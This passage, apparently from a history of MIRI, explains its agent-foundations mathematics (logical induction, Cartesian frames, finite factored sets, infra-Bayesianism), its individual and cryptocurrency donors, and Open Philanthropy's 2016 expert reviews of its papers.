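The result's creators suggested that economists and game theorists could use it in place of models in which people instantly know every consequence of their beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, relates it to a long philosophical literature on reasoners who don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. A favourable outside review of logical induction helped MIRI win a larger grant from Open Philanthropy.

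### Trusting a successor

Logical induction also made some progress on the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a program that acts only on what it can prove from trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms. MIRI's researchers called the wider problem "tiling". Demski describes it as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve particular properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The agent could change everything else about itself. Demski hoped the answer would show how to build AI systems that want to keep their safety properties, and when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

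A logical inductor can trust its future beliefs because it uses probabilities instead of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem that says roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The left-hand side is the probability that the reasoner gives φ today, on the assumption that it will later give φ a probability above p. For example, a logical inductor that doubts φ today still gives φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent on the assumption that it will later consider φ more than 95 per cent likely.

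The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because this kind of trust is sometimes a mistake. For example, let φ be the statement "I will later give this statement a probability below 50 per cent". The reasoner can work out today that if it later gives φ a probability of 50 per cent or more, φ is false.

A logical inductor also develops limited confidence in the axioms it reasons from. It comes to expect that ordinary arithmetic has no contradiction that can be proved within any length a program can specify in advance, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is free of contradictions.

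This is real progress, but it falls far short of a program that can safely approve its replacement. The theorem is about the later beliefs of the same reasoning process. A successor could have a completely different design, and even one with accurate beliefs could use them to pursue bad goals. Combining logical induction with a theory of decisions also proved difficult, and Demski and Garrabrant cite Garrabrant's 2017 post "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory". Demski was still looking for the conditions under which one intelligence can trust another when the team left MIRI in 2024.

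### Agents that are part of the world

*Embedded Agency*, which introduced Alexei and Emmy, is mainly a guide to open problems. It was meant to improve safety by helping researchers understand agents in Emmy's position. It drew partly on results already published in academic venues. For example, a 2015 logic workshop published a paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano on "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that lets agents reason about other agents as complex as themselves.

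Researchers outside MIRI later turned some of the complaints about AIXI, the idealised agent that Alexei resembles, into theorems. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define how AIXI was supposed to fail as a model of an embedded agent, and to prove that these failures occur. They concentrated on a version of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its observations. Hutter invented AIXI and works at Google DeepMind, so the paper is good evidence that the subject interests people beyond MIRI's circle. However, proving that AIXI fails in these ways does not provide a model to replace it.

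Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are an attempt to supply one piece of a new model. MIRI (2020) hoped that they would let researchers treat the boundary between agent and environment as the result of how they choose to divide up a situation. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame as

C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of options open to the environment, and the dot is a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair. A frame is therefore a table with a row for each thing the agent could do and a column for each thing the environment could do.

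Suppose two warehouse robots can each turn left or right. If we count the first as the agent and the second as its environment, the table has two rows and two columns. If we count the pair as a single agent and nothing else varies, the table has four rows and one column. Both tables contain the same four outcomes. Garrabrant used precisely defined ways of transforming one table into another to study when one agent is part of a larger one.

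Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, so Garrabrant could draw on existing theory, and the new contribution was mostly the interpretation. The definition also assumes that somebody has already listed the options of the agent and the environment. To apply it to a language model, researchers would first have to find something that counts as an agent among the network's billions of numbers, and Cartesian frames provide no method for this.

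Garrabrant's next project, finite factored sets, was about time. When an agent can act on a prediction of its own action, it is unclear whether the prediction or the action comes first, which is a problem for decision theories. MIRI announced finite factored sets in 2021 as a "major new result".

Researchers usually study cause and effect with diagrams of arrows between variables, a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and describes each one as a combination of separate factors. With two coin tosses, for example, each coin is a factor. A variable's "history" is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of the first toss contains only the first coin, and the history of whether the coins match contains both. The first toss counts as coming before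 the match because its history is contained in the match's history.

Data can be misleading about this order. If both coins are fair, knowing the first toss doesn't help you predict whether the coins match, so the two look unrelated. But if the second coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the chance of a match is 90 per cent after a head on the first coin and 10 per cent after a tail. Garrabrant proved that two variables are conditionally independent under every probability distribution on the factored set exactly when they have a relation he calls conditional orthogonality, which depends only on the factors. In the simplest case, two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factor.

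The theorem gives researchers a new way to infer the order of events from patterns in data. It covers only finite sets. To apply it to AI safety, someone would have to identify the relevant factors in a working system and show that their order helps explain the system's decisions.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the evidence. If none of the hypotheses is true, it can become very confident in a false one. Any agent in Emmy's position faces this problem, and Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with it.

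An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some questions open. Instead of one probability distribution it contains a set of them, M, with no view about which is more likely. In the simplest version, the agent picks the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the best guaranteed result:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over every μ in M, of the expected reward from π under μ

The full theory attaches a weight and a constant to each distribution. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their value to the constant instead of discarding it. This keeps a plan that looked best beforehand from looking wrong halfway through.

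MIRI thought the framework could apply to many of its problems, including decision theory and embedded agency. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a guarantee for one simple setting, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. She showed that the agent's expected total shortfall, or "regret", over N rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to √N. If the agent plays a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on its average regret per round falls about tenfold. She left full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's next situation, for later work. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) cites the bandit paper and studies a related problem.

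Some of this mathematics has reached journals. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published an earlier paper by Kosoy and Appel on a Bayesian way to approximate answers that would take too long to calculate.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Most of them were at universities, and they did the work through SPAR, a research mentoring programme. A workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper.

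Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a simple choice between two options. The agent was given only a range for each option's probability of paying out, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It chose the second because its worst case was better, 0.4 rather than 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that a conventional agent would make the same choice if it treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely.

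A more demanding test included a trap. One option paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also had some chance of costing 1,000 points. The researchers compared their agent with conventional agents that started with a right or wrong estimate of how common risky worlds were. These are the results for agents that always chose the option they currently rated best:

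| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Conventional, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Conventional, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Conventional, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a conventional agent that was badly overconfident about safety, but no better than one with an accurate estimate of the risk. When most worlds were safe, it lost a lot of reward by being cautious, as one would expect of an agent that always prepares for the worst. The results do not show how the agent would handle a truth it had failed to consider, which is the problem that motivated the theory, because its hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds.

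The agent is also very far from a modern AI system. It handles only problems that have a few possible outcomes and in which its actions never change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended it to large sets of hypotheses or to function approximation, which lets a neural network handle situations it has never seen.

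## Individual and community donors

Individual donors paid for most of MIRI's early mathematics. In 2015, MIRI took in about $1.6 million, only $167,000 of it from grants. That summer, one supporter gave $10 and another gave $25,000. By 2021, the largest individual gifts were worth several million dollars and came in cryptocurrency.

### The yearly fundraisers

MIRI asked for much of this money in drives that lasted a few weeks. The 2013 summer drive raised $400,000 from dozens of donors. On the last evening, MIRI announced on Facebook that it was $555 short, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013). Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, made a much larger gift that year in the currency Ripple. MIRI (2018) reported that it made up 33 per cent of its 2013 contributions.

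In 2014 more than 100 donors gave over $400,000. McCaleb launched another currency, Stellar, during the drive. MIRI received more than 850,000 units from over 3,000 accounts, but did not count them towards the total and warned that their market value was unstable.

MIRI ran both a summer and a winter drive in 2015, and one main drive in each of the next two years. The summer drive and the two later ones raised the following:

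| Drive | Lowest target | Raised | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000 | $631,957 | 263 | about $2,400 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 | about $2,350 |
| December 2017 | $625,000 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $7,000 |

Soares (2015) set five fundraising targets and told donors what MIRI would do at each one, because he wanted them to decide collectively how fast MIRI grew. With $250,000, it could add one to three researchers to its team of five. With $500,000, it could build a team of ten and hire specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science that MIRI wanted to use to study programs that reason about themselves. With $1.5 million, it would recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and with $6 million, it would start a second research team with a different approach.

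The drive passed the second target but ended far below the third. On the final morning, with the total at $543,373, MIRI (2015) announced that it was hiring three new full-time researchers that year. It received almost $89,000 more before it published the result in *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015). Donors could check whether MIRI had hired the people it promised, but the targets did not commit it to solving any particular problem.

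The 2016 drive fell about $160,000 short, and MIRI made up the difference from other gifts in November and December. Shortly before the drive began, MIRI (2016) reported a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, more than half of what 251 people then gave in the drive. Borgeson is a computational biologist who co-founded Recursion Pharmaceuticals and led its machine-learning work. He later joined MIRI's board and helped with recruiting. MIRI announced his gift without giving his reasons.

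### Why donors said they gave

Some of the smaller donors did explain their giving. Soares, posting as So8res, also put his 2015 appeal on LessWrong, and readers commented with what they had given (*MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*, So8res, 2015). A user called iceman gave $25,000, with another $6,000 to come from an employer. A user called Rain gave $5,000 on top of $1,000 a month. When somebody asked where the money came from, Rain listed a "somewhat upper middle class job", a low cost of living and inexpensive hobbies.

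Davis Kingsley gave $200 because the previous year's developments looked "very promising". Another donor, who was planning to give $180, trusted the people at MIRI and wrote that the year had been astounding only to someone who didn't know the staff and couldn't see their abilities. A third gave $540 to help MIRI reach the target that would pay for type theorists. Someone replying anonymously, probably the same donor, promised to give more because of the type theory but ruled out giving thousands. This person reserved sums that large for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and called MIRI a "hobby-horse organization".

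That last donor gave $540 because they liked the subject and were willing to pay a limited amount for it, which is different from believing that the research would make AI safe. Only a small share of the 263 donors posted comments, and most of those named only a sum, so the comments aren't enough to tell how common each reason was.

Supporters also used the thread to argue about where the money should go. Wei Dai asked what the second research team would work on, and Soares asked him which approaches he found most promising. Wei Dai expected artificial neural networks to become the first AGI, and he wanted a team to study what would happen when such a system became very powerful without quite sharing human values. Though sympathetic to MIRI, he in effect told it in 2015, before it had a machine-learning agenda, that the mathematics of ideal agents left out the kind of system he expected people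 to build.

### Trust in particular people

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report contains the fullest explanation from any MIRI donor. The fund pools donations from people who prefer to let its managers choose the recipients. One manager, Oliver Habryka, recommended $50,000 for MIRI, out of about $923,000 the fund recommended in that round.

Habryka thought that a basic theory of intelligent agents was plausibly necessary for safe AGI, and saw MIRI as trying to do for agents what Turing and Shannon had done for computing and information. Logical induction surprised him because he had been pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could make progress at all. He wasn't sure that the result would be useful, but he took it as some evidence that the methods could make progress.

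Most of Habryka's other reasons concerned people. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when doing so brought no funding, status or stable social life, and he took this as a strong sign of integrity. He expected such people to make good decisions when the right action was not rewarded. He also reasoned that when MIRI did something strange, it would often be right even if he could not see why. This gave him a reason to fund projects he could not evaluate himself.

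The first part of this argument is fairly strong. Someone who works for years on an unpopular problem for little reward probably believes in it. But sincere people also spend years on research that fails, and Habryka's further step makes failure harder to notice. A donor would normally ask about a puzzling decision, but on Habryka's reasoning the donor should often assume that MIRI knows best.

He also gave weight to MIRI's other supporters. He trusted Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, among others. He also named Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, whose perspectives he valued though he did not necessarily trust them directly. MIRI announced a $600,000 grant from BERI in the same month. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has since given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several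 recommenders assess applications before the funders decide what to fund.

A list of respected backers is useful evidence if each of them judged the research separately, but much weaker evidence if some gave because they trusted the same few people or because the others were giving. Habryka did not say how independent their judgements were, and he may not have known.

Finally, he thought MIRI's staff were exceptionally competent. His examples were programmers who had been early employees at successful start-ups, a core developer of the programming language Haskell, and the operations team. These were good reasons to expect the engineering-heavy programme to go well, but they had little to do with whether the mathematicians were working on the right problems.

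The $50,000 grant was small given all this praise. Habryka explained that MIRI's finances were already solid, so extra money would do less there than elsewhere, and that he would have thought very differently with tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. But he was uneasy about this reasoning. If a few projects do most of the good because of their staff and choice of problem, they should stay good as they grow, and donors should keep funding them. He also found it hard to identify those projects, however, and thought that funding many organisations was a way to find them. Too much money can also lead an organisation to hire too many people or lose its focus. He concluded that he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more.

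### Work that nobody else would fund

MIRI told donors that working outside universities and companies let it choose problems that neither profit nor academic publishing rewarded. Some donors found this persuasive. Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed AI safety organisations every year for six years to help people decide where to give. Larks, who admitted having failed to "reduce charity selection to a science", read what each organisation had produced, weighed it subjectively against the money it had spent, and donated accordingly.

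One of these reviews described MIRI's work as a "long-shot bet" that its specific view of the situation was correct. Larks thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did more mainstream work, and Larks singled out the former for how much it produced on a small budget. A donor who cared only about output per dollar might well have preferred it to MIRI. The case for funding MIRI was that nobody else would take over its research if it closed.

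Each extra dollar matters more when research is neglected, because nobody else would have supplied it. In the donor's calculation given earlier, neglect increases a gift's effect on S, the chance that researchers finish the theory in time, but does not change N, the chance that safe AI needs the theory. Useless projects can be neglected too, so a donor still has to judge whether MIRI's view is likely enough to justify a gift.

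An individual can take that bet without persuading a committee. This freedom mattered most before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI in 2016, when few large funders were interested. It mattered less by the time Larks stopped writing the reviews. Larks stopped partly because they took so long and partly because large donors were funding the field much better. Larks thought a small donor considering a large organisation had two choices, both unattractive.

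The donor could give to an organisation that the big funders already supported. But if a foundation intends to make sure a group has $1 million, and a small donor gives the group $1,000, the foundation can give $999,000 and spend the other $1,000 on something else. The group's budget stays the same, and the small donor has in effect given to the foundation. The donor could instead give to an organisation that the big funders had rejected. This would add the full $1,000 to its budget, but Larks thought there was a high chance that the donor was wrong. The donor could also look for small organisations that the big funders had never heard of, but MIRI was not one of those.

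Larks's second point is somewhat weaker for theoretical research than for most charity. A foundation's rejection is good evidence against a project when the foundation can judge the work, and Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's. But most small donors were even less able to judge it, because they had less time and usually knew less mathematics. The exceptions were people who had followed the research closely for years, and for them the freedom to disagree with a foundation was valuable.

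### What rising cryptocurrency prices did

The 2017 drive raised four times the previous year's total from only 43 per cent more donors. MIRI reported that two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum, and about 90 per cent of that came from four sources. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, gave $763,970. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251. The professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley supplied about $300,000.

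The poker players and the group Raising for Effective Giving had offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations. MIRI's supporters used up its $300,000 share of the offer within two weeks. Donors in the same challenge gave $588,000 to GiveDirectly and $416,000 to the Good Food Institute. The players backed a varied list of charities and let other donors direct the money, so their contribution is weak evidence of what they thought of agent foundations.

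Most of the 358 donors gave less than $500, but 42 people gave between $5,000 and $50,000. Together those 42 gave $631,595, more than the entire 2016 drive raised. MIRI's growth in 2017 therefore did not come only from the cryptocurrency boom. Over the full year it raised $5.85 million from 745 contributors, 38 per cent more than the number in 2016. Even without cryptocurrency it raised about $3.4 million, one and a half times its 2016 total, although most of that increase came from a larger Open Philanthropy grant.

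MIRI attributed much of the rest to the cryptocurrency community, which had "responded to the crypto boom with a great deal of generosity". Rising prices can enlarge a gift even if the donor's opinion of the recipient stays the same. For example, a donor who decides to give away a tenth of their 1,000 coins will give $1,000 if each coin is worth $10, but $100,000 if the price rises to $1,000.

MIRI's later ratings of its own public research do not suggest that 2017 was an especially good year for theory. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), decision theory stayed at 3 and robust delegation, which includes the problem of trusting a successor, stayed at 4. Work on how an agent can model a world that contains it fell from 5 to 2. MIRI published these ratings at the end of 2018, so donors could not have seen them in 2017. Still, they show that MIRI's income and mathematical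 progress could move in opposite directions.

MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, a little over a third of what it raised. It said the surplus let it pursue its growth plans with far more confidence, and those plans now relied on hiring engineers. MIRI's most successful year of individual giving up to then therefore helped pay for the programme that replaced agent foundations as its main effort.

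### The gifts of May 2021

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders said the programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. Five months later MIRI received what were then its two largest individual gifts, which it announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had already given $1.01 million in 2017. The investor donated 3,001 units of MKR, a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, a lending and currency project. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. Buterin then gave 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, ether, worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 each. At $1,000 each, they would have been worth $1.05 million.

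MIRI thanked both donors without stating their reasons, and nothing the donors published makes those reasons clear. They may have admired MIRI's honesty about the failure, hoped to pay for whatever it tried next, or never read the December announcement. In June 2022 Buterin tweeted that he wanted to make the world more like dath ilan, a parallel Earth in Yudkowsky's fiction where rich people show off their wealth by supporting public goods. Fortune (2022) reported that he was encouraging people to donate to cryptocurrency projects at the time. The tweet shows that he liked at least one of Yudkowsky's ideas, but not why he gave money to MIRI.

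MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the anonymous gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The yearly allowance would have covered between a third and a half of MIRI's annual spending in that period. The arrangement gave MIRI some security while it looked for a new plan, and prevented it from spending the whole sum on rapid expansion.

MIRI described a limit on when it could spend the gift but mentioned no limit on what it could spend the money on, so the terms did not protect any particular kind of research. In 2021 MIRI called the donations contributions to its "research program". By 2023 research was no longer its priority, and in June 2024 the Agent Foundations team left. The last $5.59 million, more than a third of the gift, became available in January 2025, enough for about ten months at MIRI's 2024 rate of spending.

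The investor could have kept the tokens, donated some each year, and stopped when MIRI changed course. But the price of MKR might have fallen, and MIRI could not have planned around money it might never receive. It is unknown whether the investor considered this option or minded the change of course.

### Buterin on another change of strategy

Buterin has commented publicly on another recipient that changed direction, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, to which he also gave in 2021. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) summarises his 13 March 2026 statement about the gift. The developers of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency, had sent him a large quantity of it as a marketing tactic. When its price soared, he suspected a bubble and hurried to give much of it away. He sold some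 and gave about half of the rest to the institute.

He expected the institute to be able to sell its share for only $10–25 million because there were so few buyers. The institute raised about $500 million, at least twenty times his estimate.

Buterin recalled that the institute had shown him a roadmap covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out the truth. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him as saying that it later turned to large-scale cultural and political campaigning about AI. He worried that political action backed by "big money pools" could easily have unintended results. He would rather fund open-source technology that makes society harder to damage, such as secure hardware and systems for detecting pandemics. But he supported some of the institute's recent moves, as MEXC also reported. According to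 EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he insisted that giving the institute money had not involved him in its policy decisions.

Buterin's statement was about the Future of Life Institute and is not a complaint about MIRI, although MIRI also moved from research towards political advocacy after accepting his money. He remembers the Future of Life Institute presenting him with a comprehensive plan. When he gave to MIRI in 2021, however, he could have known that its plan had failed, because MIRI had announced this five months earlier and said it was looking for another.

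## How Open Philanthropy judged the research

Open Philanthropy recommended $14.6 million in general support for MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Before the first grant, it asked experts to read some of MIRI's mathematics in detail, and it published many of their reviews. Most were unfavourable, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support three times and paid more per year each time.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

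Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff already had doubts about MIRI. GiveWell (2010) published a post whose writer thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but did not consider MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, a strong opportunity for donors. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted it was hard to assess the value of such tools so long before anyone might need them, and Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, replied that this was exactly his issue.

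In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute then wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, either to build such a system itself or to help others build one. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose the institute had designed a superintelligent system, had what it believed was an airtight argument that the system's goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched the system on, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of experience still discover that a security proof is wrong or relies on a bad definition of security.

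Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, carries out the action it scores highest. He thought that if programmers could build very capable tools, they could use them to study safety, and the tools might make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. He expected AI to develop in ways nobody had foreseen, and had told Tallinn that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He put the chance that the institute's theory would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant above 90 per cent.

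His criticism of the institute was harsher. He saw no clear goals by which outsiders could measure its progress, and he thought it had passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing commercially useful inventions or winning endorsements from more accomplished people. He was also troubled that someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He rejected the argument that donors should support it even if its chance of success was tiny. He thought withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating, partly because the institute would then have a reason to improve.

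Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. It narrowed its work to research in 2013.

Karnofsky's point about untested proofs applies less to MIRI's later case for agent foundations, which did not rely on proving a machine safe. His doubt about whether the theory would be relevant to real AI systems applies just as much, and Open Philanthropy's advisers raised it again in 2016.

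### How the 2016 review worked

By 2016 Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director. He, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey considered a grant to MIRI, with Beckstead leading the investigation. They found MIRI unusually hard to assess because its work did not fit neatly into any academic field.

MIRI sent them five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

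- a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that reason about their own proofs
- an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximating answers that take too long to calculate
- "Inductive Coherence", on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on predicting the results of long calculations
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

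Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its advisers.

The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the first four results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It asked the outside reviewers how new, difficult and well argued the work was, and whether it improved the understanding of reasoning with limited time. It asked the advisers whether the work advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of it would make AI safer.

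MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote their own reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. The three decision-makers and the advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

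The investigation was thorough for a $500,000 grant, but it had a serious gap. The outside reviewers read two papers that had led to logical induction but did not see logical induction itself. They also did not read MIRI's paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that learn to predict one another. In an email written before the reviews, Soares had given that paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review, higher than for any paper the outsiders read (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*).

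### What the reviewers wrote

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper received the most praise. It deals with the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor. Their solution gives each program slightly stronger axioms than its successor, by having it assume that one more extremely large set exists. A program that assumes n + 1 of these sets can trust what its successor proves by assuming n. The programmers can make the chain of successors as long as they like, but they must choose its length in advance. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the idea in HOL, a logic that programmers use to check proofs by computer.

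In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built such a tower of self-reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic for checking proofs. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on any self-updating software, and they appeared not to have built the proof checker inside HOL that such software would need.

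The two advisers who reviewed the paper were less impressed by its relevance. One thought it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other considered it the most impressive of the MIRI work they knew, but less promising than typical AI safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, with proofs as an occasional aid. The adviser thought that if somebody did build an AI system that reasoned by proof, there would probably be easier ways around the obstacle and more time to find them.

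"Inductive Coherence" was less successful even as mathematics. It gives a method for estimating the probabilities of mathematical statements. The estimates improve as the computer runs longer and eventually become consistent with the logical relationships between the statements. One outside reviewer pointed out that the running time was doubly exponential. If it grew as 2^(2ⁿ), for example, a computer would need about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. The reviewer also suspected that no program could work out how close an early estimate was to the final one, in which case someone who had to decide soon would not know whether to rely on the early estimate. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

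An adviser raised a different objection, that the guarantee concerned how capable a reasoner would become and gave little assurance of its safety. A reasoner that misses a pattern may be safe if its uncertainty estimates are accurate, and one that satisfies the guarantee can still be certain of something false, provided that it would correct the mistake with more time. The adviser preferred research like that on Q-learning, a standard way to train a program by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning makes programs systematically too optimistic about the situations they might reach, and had developed a version that corrects this and performs better.

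The reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence" were the most damaging. The paper describes a program that predicts the results of calculations whose answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and wrote that the validity of the results could not be established, though the proofs could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Another thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two".

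### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews, Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast them. Soares gave probabilities that the outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, although he warned that he had not thought about the numbers very hard. They can be compared with the reactions that Open Philanthropy described and the reviews it published:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Reaction |
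|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little that was new, with gaps in the proofs |

Soares correctly predicted that most of the reviews would be lukewarm or worse, but he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good review, and it received the best one. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. He later acknowledged that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications that supplied the missing steps.

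He also accepted much of the other criticism. He agreed with almost all of the review that mentioned a graduate student and a day or two, and conceded that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples. But he had a good answer to a reviewer who wondered why the researchers had not used a simple, standard method that gives more weight to the predictors that have done best so far.

Soares explained that the paper included an example to show why the standard method fails. In an example of this kind, someone tosses a fair coin and repeats the result for a long run of days, then tosses again for a much longer run, and so on. The answers for each run arrive only when it ends. The right prediction at the start of every run is 50 per cent. But after a long run of heads, the predictor that always predicts heads has the best record, so the standard method relies on it and predicts heads for the next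 run.

His main defence was that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" were not particularly compelling alone, but that MIRI's attempts to combine their advantages had produced logical induction. "Inductive Coherence" described how to respect logical relationships between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" described how to learn from patterns in which statements are true. The simple methods for doing each of these did not work together. MIRI called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable, but said logical induction made it more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

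Since logical induction was MIRI's most complete result of the period, this is strong evidence that the reviewers underestimated the two papers' value as steps towards better mathematics. It does not resolve the advisers' doubts about safety, because a better theory of ideal reasoning could still be irrelevant to the AI systems people build.

Soares thought those doubts came from two disagreements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first. In his view, other machine-learning researchers were well placed to do work like the correction to Q-learning, so MIRI would add more by studying problems they were unlikely to take up.

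With his reply, Soares published comments that Yudkowsky had written before the reviews. In them, Yudkowsky argued that difficult proofs were a poor sign of progress. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought complicated solutions showed where MIRI was still "flailing around". If he was right, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from reviewers' estimates of difficulty, but he offered no other measure that an outsider could easily apply.

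### The verdict, and why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. Its advisers thought the work they reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They considered the lack of supervision important because they expected a supervised student to produce substantially more. The comparison covers only the reviewed results, which MIRI had chosen under Open Philanthropy's restrictions, not everything MIRI had produced since 2013.

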